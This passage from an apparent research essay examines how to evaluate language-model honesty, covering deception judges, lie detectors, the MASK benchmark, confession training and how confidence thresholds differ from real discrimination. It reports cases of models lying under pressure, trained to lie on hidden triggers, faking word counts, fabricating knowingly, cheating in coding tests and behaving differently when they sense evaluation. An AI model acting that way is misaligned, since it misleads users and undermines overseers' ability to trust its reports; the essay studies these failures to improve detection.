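All these AUROCs depend on the judge. Human labelers agreed with 94% of the judge's deception flags, and the judge flagged 89% of the responses they considered deceptive. Agreement with other models was lower. On a balanced sample of 600 responses, the judge agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 82% and with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 70%, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with each other on 90%. A stronger judge might have been a better choice. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) found that larger models were generally better at detecting lies, with some exceptions.

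The judge's input may also have included some of the belief reports that were meant to be hidden from it. The researchers removed the reports from the final reply but left the reasoning unchanged. In one published example, GPT-OSS's reasoning places its answer in the category "almost certainly incorrect". The judge had instructions not to flag a response for low belief alone, but such remarks could still have influenced its judgments and raised the AUROC of belief.

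Belief could also separate flagged from unflagged answers just because the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The judge normally left an answer unflagged if it matched the reference, so correct answers fall mostly in the unflagged group. Asad and colleagues don't report a comparison between deceptive answers and honest mistakes, which would show whether low belief is a sign of deception in particular.

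It also isn't always clear what the belief question means. A sales pitch or a choice between two patients can't be factually correct in the way a birthplace can. When Qwen rates its plan for selling counterfeits "almost certainly incorrect", the rating may mean that the plan is wrong to carry out. Low belief would then still be a useful warning, but it wouldn't be an estimate of truth.

### Rating the answer in a new conversation

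A model told to give an incorrect answer may report low belief in it only because the instruction is still in its context. To check this, Asad and colleagues showed each model the question and its answer in a new conversation, without the instruction, the reasoning or the earlier reports, and asked it to report its belief again.

On ThoughtCrime, Qwen and GPT-OSS still reported an average belief of about 0.05 in the falsehoods they had been instructed to give. On the other two benchmarks, belief in instructed falsehoods usually rose, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27. For answers given under the neutral prompt, Qwen and GLM reported an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 in flagged answers and 0.77 to 0.81 in unflagged ones. The original instruction therefore can't fully explain the lower belief scores.

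However, the instruction evidently lowered Qwen's belief in answers that it otherwise rated as plausible. For answers under the falsehood prompts that the judge hadn't flagged, average belief was between 0.06 and 0.57 in the original conversation and between 0.47 and 0.94 in the new one.

The second rating doesn't establish that the model knew its answer was misleading when it wrote it, because the new conversation still shows the answer, and a reader can often tell from a sales pitch for counterfeits that something is wrong. Asad and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the internal activity of Qwen and GPT-OSS. While the models were judging finished responses, linear formulas could separate flagged responses from unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. The same formulas did no better than randomly chosen formulas on activity recorded while the models were writing their responses.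 This may be a weakness of the method, since response length strongly influenced the recorded activity.

### Can models recognise their own falsehoods?

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that state falsehoods without being asked to lie or play a role. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often made false claims but sometimes answered correctly, which suggests they had the information. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own responses, it identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

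These are mostly questions of fact, so a verdict of "false" has a clearer meaning here than it does for a sales pitch. The result also suggests that a model can suppress a fact in its answer and still use it when checking that answer. But it doesn't show that a model has special insight into its own false answers, because the uncensored model did at least as well by reading the same text. Asad and colleagues could test for such insight by having a second model rate belief in each answer. If its ratings separated flagged from unflagged answers as well as the first model's own reports did, those reports would add nothing.

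Low reported belief can expose a false answer only if the model doesn't accept the answer as true. Models trained to give false answers can report high belief in them, so their reports don't expose those answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that such a model may not be lying, since it may have come to believe what it says or may be repeating a learned response.

They therefore tested lie detectors on 13 fine-tuned models whose written reasoning showed that they knew what they were denying. One detector asks the model whether it lied and reads its internal activity as it answers yes or no, instead of relying on the answer itself. Another reads the activity during the original answer. The table shows median results for these models and for ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers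 not flagged as lies.

| Detector | Measure | Prompted lies | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at the reply to "did you lie?" | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Activity during the answer | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Both detectors lost discrimination, but the second one's balanced accuracy of 0.52 exaggerates its loss. Cooney and colleagues had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, and the second detector's threshold worked badly on the fine-tuned models. Assuming equal variances, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 could reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The two detectors discriminated equally well on these models, and their balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.52) differ mainly because of their thresholds.

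A judge that read the models' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this figure is partly an artefact, because they kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The judge that flagged deception in *Confidently Deceptive* also relied on the written reasoning, so it was more likely to miss deception that a model didn't spell out. The study can't show whether belief would have been low in those cases.

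## What does each outcome imply for an honesty evaluation?

An honesty evaluation tests whether a model's statements match what it takes to be true, whether or not those statements are correct. When a prompt changes a model's confidence reports, the evaluator needs to know whether the reports moved closer to the model's own estimate. AUROC and d-prime don't measure this directly.

### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

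*The MASK Benchmark* separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model about the same fact with and without pressure. The pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false claim, for instance in a press statement. Neutral prompts ask about the fact three times, and for yes/no facts two more questions ask about it indirectly. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief itself is false. A model that holds a false belief and repeats it under pressure is therefore inaccurate but honest.

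Accuracy and honesty scores can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Calibration is also different from honesty. A model that sincerely reports a 90% chance of being right, but is right 60% of the time, is honest and badly calibrated. If a model estimates 60% but reports 90%, and happens to be right 90% of the time, its reports are well calibrated even though they misstate its estimate. Some developers still count calibration as part of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the card lists it alongside truthfulness and non-deception.

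MASK would miss that misreport because it compares which claims a model makes, not how sure it sounds. It doesn't count a lie when a model leans towards an answer if asked neutrally but says it is certain of the same answer under pressure.

Evasion also counts toward the honesty score, which is the share of examples without a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples, so it scored about 73%. But no model was explicitly honest on more than 46%, so at least 27 points of Claude's score came from examples where it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. A prompt that makes a model more evasive can therefore raise its score even if the model makes no more honest statements than before.

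Better self-knowledge wouldn't necessarily make a model more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored lower on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt asked for conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, the model recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false but wrote the text anyway, partly because it judged the request to be low-harm. In a separate audit, the same model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task, so a single honesty score would hide one of these results.

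### When only the threshold moves

A pure threshold shift towards caution means that users will see fewer confident errors. If the model had been overclaiming, say by reporting 90% for answers that are right 70% of the time, the lower numbers are also more accurate. But the model is no better at recognising its errors.

Anthropic reports a result that looks like a shift in the other direction. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in 41 topics, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the two models have about the same knowledge, roughly half of the extra answers must have been right, which is what we would expect if Mythos 5.1 had started to answer questions on which its confidence was near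 50%.

The net score can't show whether such a change is welcome, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right adds nothing to the score on average. A user who prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer is worse off. If the model also states these answers as plainly as the ones it is sure of, it gives a misleading impression without contradicting any belief that MASK would detect. The comparison is between two models' decisions to answer, so it can't establish that discrimination stayed the same.

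### A model that admits more

Suppose an evaluator asks a model after each conversation whether it misled the user, and knows from other evidence when it did. With a new prompt, the model admits to 80% of the cases where it misled the user, up from 60%, which looks like a large gain in candour.

| | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases admitted | 60% | 80% |
| Innocent cases admitted | 10% | 24% |
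| d-prime | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.07 |

The model also makes more than twice as many false admissions. With the original d-prime, lowering the threshold until the model made admissions in 24% of innocent cases would have raised its admissions in real cases to just under 80%. The rise in real admissions is therefore almost entirely a threshold shift. To produce the same rise without more false admissions, d-prime would have had to reach about 2.1.

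This calculation assumes equal variances. With a z-ROC slope of 0.8, the same shift would have raised admissions of real cases to only 76%, and better discrimination would have to explain the remaining four percentage points. With 100 real and 100 innocent conversations under each prompt, the 95% interval for the difference in d-prime would extend about 0.57 either side of the estimate, so even equal d-prime estimates couldn't rule out a sizeable gain.

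The shift may still be useful, depending on how often the model misleads people and how much work it takes to check a false admission. The next table shows the effect of the new prompt on 1,000 conversations.

| Conversations in which the model misled the user | Extra real cases admitted | Extra false admissions | False admissions per extra real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 133 | 13.3 |
| 200 | 40 | 112 | 2.8 |
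| 500 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |

If the model misled 50 users, the new prompt is worthwhile only if missing a real case is worse than having to check about 13 false admissions. That is plausible for an agent that may have deleted a customer's records, since a person can often check the claim in a minute. It is less plausible for a chatbot's summary of a film. Each admission is also less informative under the new prompt, because the share that are true falls from 24% to 15%.

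A developer's own figures can make such a shift look like better self-reporting. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report, called a "confession", on whether its answer followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowered the reward for the main answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess an average of 4.4% of the time.

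That figure combines the rate of misbehaviour with the rate of missed confessions. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, it failed to confess to 9% of its violations, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of the cases, it failed to confess to 44%. The combined rate also falls when only the threshold moves. In the example with 50 misled users, it drops from 2% to 1% under the new prompt. OpenAI publishes a chart that separates all four combinations of behaviour and confession, and readers should rely on that chart instead of the headline figure.

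An agreement rate has a similar weakness. *The MASK Benchmark* includes a check in which the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. If half of those statements were lies, the model could have reached this figure by admitting 70% of its lies and calling 3% of its honest statements false, or by admitting 97% and calling 30% false. The d-prime is 2.4 in both cases, even though the model wrongly retracts far more honest statements in the second.

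### When discrimination improves

If a new prompt raises AUROC on the same stored answers by more than a repeat run would, the baseline reports lacked information that the model can supply. This doesn't show that the model had been hiding its doubts, because the old question may have elicited them poorly or the new prompt may have led the model to do more checking.

Giving the model the same amount of reasoning under both prompts tests whether extra checking explains the difference between them. Poor elicitation should affect all kinds of answers, while concealment should depend on whether the model has something to gain from appearing right. A useful experiment would therefore give the model a reason to hide mistakes in a random half of the stored answers. If the baseline reports are less informative for that half, and a prompt for candour removes the difference, concealment becomes a much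 more likely explanation.

One of OpenAI's examples contains both withheld doubt and new checking. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that guaranteeing the counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In the confession, it counted again, found that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words, and reported that it had failed to follow the instruction.

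The model had the doubt before it answered, but the printed labels left it out. The finding about the first sentence came from the recount. An evaluator who saw the answer and the confession but not the reasoning couldn't have told how much the model knew when it wrote the labels. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to the model not noticing its mistake, so a failure to confess is weak evidence of concealment by itself.

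### When discrimination falls, or nothing changes

We would expect AUROC to fall if a model began to hide its errors, because it would give its wrong answers the same confidence as its right ones. But AUROC also falls when confidence reports become more erratic or more saturated.

Averaging repeated reports recovers some of the discrimination lost to noise, but it wouldn't help if the model consistently reported high confidence in its wrong answers, whether to hide the errors or because it had misjudged the answers.

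Saturation appears as a narrow range of reports. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) had 20 models answer questions and then choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers and withdrew wrong ones no more often than right ones. Its high rate of keeping doesn't fully explain this, since a model with a d-prime of 1.5 that withdrew 3% of its right answers would withdraw 35% of its wrong ones. The keep decisions carried almost no information about which answers were right, but that doesn't make them deceptive. Training might have taught the model to keep its answers whether or not they're right.

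Concealment becomes more plausible if the model's confidence reports separate right answers from wrong ones less well after the prompt, while another signal, such as its internal activity, separates them as well as before. But the new question may just be a worse way to elicit confidence, so the experiment with incentives is needed here too.

A prompt that changes nothing is also ambiguous. The model may report its confidence faithfully whatever the prompt, or it may have ignored the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an example involving cheating rather than confidence. In a coding environment built to tempt models into a shortcut, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%. The rates can't show whether the older model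 behaved much the same because it doesn't adjust to being tested or because it ignored the line.

To rule out that the model ignored the prompt, an evaluator can add an instruction with a known effect, such as Zhou and colleagues' order to give low confidence on almost everything, in the same place as the flattery or threats. If the model follows that order but keeps its confidence steady when a user flatters or threatens it, the steadiness is better evidence of robustness.

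### Can a threshold shift be dishonest?

It is reasonable to think that a pure threshold shift can't be dishonest when a model reports its confidence in phrases. The model still ranks its answers as its evidence warrants and has changed only its wording. "Fairly sure" has no exact boundary, and people differ over whether it means 60% or 80%. If a hospital tells a model to use the phrase only above 85%, the model that complies is following a convention, much as a weather service does when it sets a threshold for issuing warnings.

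The defence holds only if the listener knows the convention. Suppose a company's hidden instruction lowers the boundary for "fairly sure" to 40%, so that its product sounds more capable. The model still discriminates between right and wrong answers as well as before, but customers will read the phrase in its ordinary sense and trust some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

The meaning of a stated percentage depends much less on convention. A report of 90% means that about nine in ten such answers should be right. If a model estimates 75% and reports 90% because the user wants reassurance, it has misstated its estimate. Adding 15 points to every report below 85% would preserve the order of those answers and nearly all the evidence that AUROC uses. But a user who acts on anything above 85% would then rely on answers that the model rates at 71%. A threshold shift in numerical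 reports can therefore be dishonest, but it can also correct dishonesty if the baseline reports were inflated.

The charge holds only if the model's estimate stayed at 75%. A prompt might instead have raised the estimate, in which case the model is sincere but too easily swayed. We can't tell from the reports alone whether the threshold or the evidence shifted.

A more fundamental reply is that models may not treat the numbers as probabilities. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) considers the objection that a model's decisions to keep an answer or bet on it are trained rules of behaviour, not reports of an inner state. He accepts this description and asks only whether the outputs carry information about individual answers. If a model has just learned to write "90%" after a fluent answer, it never made an estimate that raising the number to 95% could contradict.

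Some evidence supports this reply. The 20 models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet that it was correct. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, both withdrew its answer and bet on it in 37% of the cases where the answer was correct. A model acting on a single probability would have little reason to do both. Kumaran's finding that verbalized confidence tracks commitment more than correctness also supports the reply, as does the heavy use of a few round numbers.

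But the reply can't be right for every model and prompt. Reports with an AUROC well above 0.9, such as those Meyer and colleagues collected on trivia questions, clearly depend on something related to correctness. If a model's repeated reports agree, and its choices to answer or decline fit them, it behaves enough like someone with an estimate for the idea of a misstatement to apply. *The MASK Benchmark* doesn't count a lie when the neutral answers are inconsistent, and this rule could be extended to confidence. An evaluator could ask for confidence several times without pressure and call a pressured report a misstatement only if it falls well outside the range of those answers.

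If the model has no stable estimate, "dishonest" is the wrong word for it, but an inflated report of 90% confidence still misleads the reader. Whoever wrote the prompt or chose to show the number to users is then mainly responsible, because they know how people will understand it.

Yes/no admissions fall between the two cases. "Did you mislead the user?" has a definite answer when the model invented a source, but not when it left out a minor drawback. A prompt may reasonably tell the model to admit borderline cases, provided the reader knows about that instruction. OpenAI's confession format reduces the problem by asking for a verdict on each instruction and a separate list of uncertainties and difficult judgements, so the model can mention a doubtful case without confessing to it.

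### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of self-reports should publish the rate of admissions in real cases and in innocent ones, along with the number of cases of each kind. A model that admits everything would get a perfect score on the first rate alone. In Cacioli's battery, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all its right answers, so a high rate of withdrawn errors would have been weak evidence that it could tell its errors from its right answers.

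The battery's main score is the difference between the two withdrawal rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 39 percentage points. A model that keeps or withdraws everything scores zero, but the score also changes with the threshold, as H − F does. Tests of confidence should likewise report both the type-2 hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

Publishing an ROC curve lets readers choose other cut-offs. A yes/no question gives only one point on the curve, so the evaluator should also ask the model for the probability that it misled the user, or record the probability it assigns to "yes". Raw scores also help catch mistakes. Cooney and colleagues reran a well-known lie detector that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. They found an error in the code that set its threshold, and with the correct threshold it caught 73% of lies.

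Results under one prompt can't show how far admissions depend on the wording. A reasonable set of prompts would include a neutral question, a paraphrase, a request for candour, and some pressure to deny wrongdoing. Inspect Evals' public implementation of the *MASK* benchmark can repeat both the pressure prompts and the belief questions, which helps separate the effect of a prompt from ordinary variation.

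One pair of prompts should differ only in whether the model has reason to think it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked a choice Mythos made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. An admission rate of 80% in a test means little if it falls to 50% when the model thinks the conversation is real.

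An independent sign of what the model believes is the hardest item to supply. Asking neutral questions is the simplest method, but it relies on the same model's answers, so a model that gives the same false answer everywhere will pass. Asking the model what it believes can also fail, because models trained to give false answers can report high belief in them. Asad and colleagues found this in some models trained to answer falsely whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a female name or a morning timestamp.

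Behaviour on another task can reveal more. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then gave the models new tasks where the belief mattered, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, in which the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The models acted on the trained belief in 60% of these cases for one base model and 78% for another. These rates are good evidence that the models had learned the belief and not only memorised a denial, even though they never stated the belief to the user.

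For confidence, the corresponding behaviour is a choice with something at stake, but the scoring has to suit what the evaluator wants to test. In one part of Cacioli's battery, a right answer earned full credit, a right answer after a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time. This need not contradict its selective withdrawals elsewhere, because answering directly gives the best expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The choice therefore can't distinguish an estimate of 60% from one of 95%. An evaluator who suspects that reports of 90% are inflated needs a penalty for wrong answers large enough that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above roughly 90%.

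A model's reasoning and internal activity can give some sign of what it registered while writing its answer. Anthropic used a tool that turns internal activity into short descriptions, and found cases in which Mythos 5.1 made something up while its activity indicated that it had registered the fabrication. In other cases, the model left out a caveat that its activity suggested it considered important. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model. Anthropic chose them because its monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they can't show how common such cases are or how often the tool would suggest fabrication in an honest answer.

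All these signs share a limit that Cooney and colleagues describe as circular. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already be able to detect the belief somewhere. They can therefore measure an evaluation's error rates only on lies where the model's real belief is detectable in some setting, and the evaluation may miss a larger share of lies from a model whose beliefs they can't detect in any setting.
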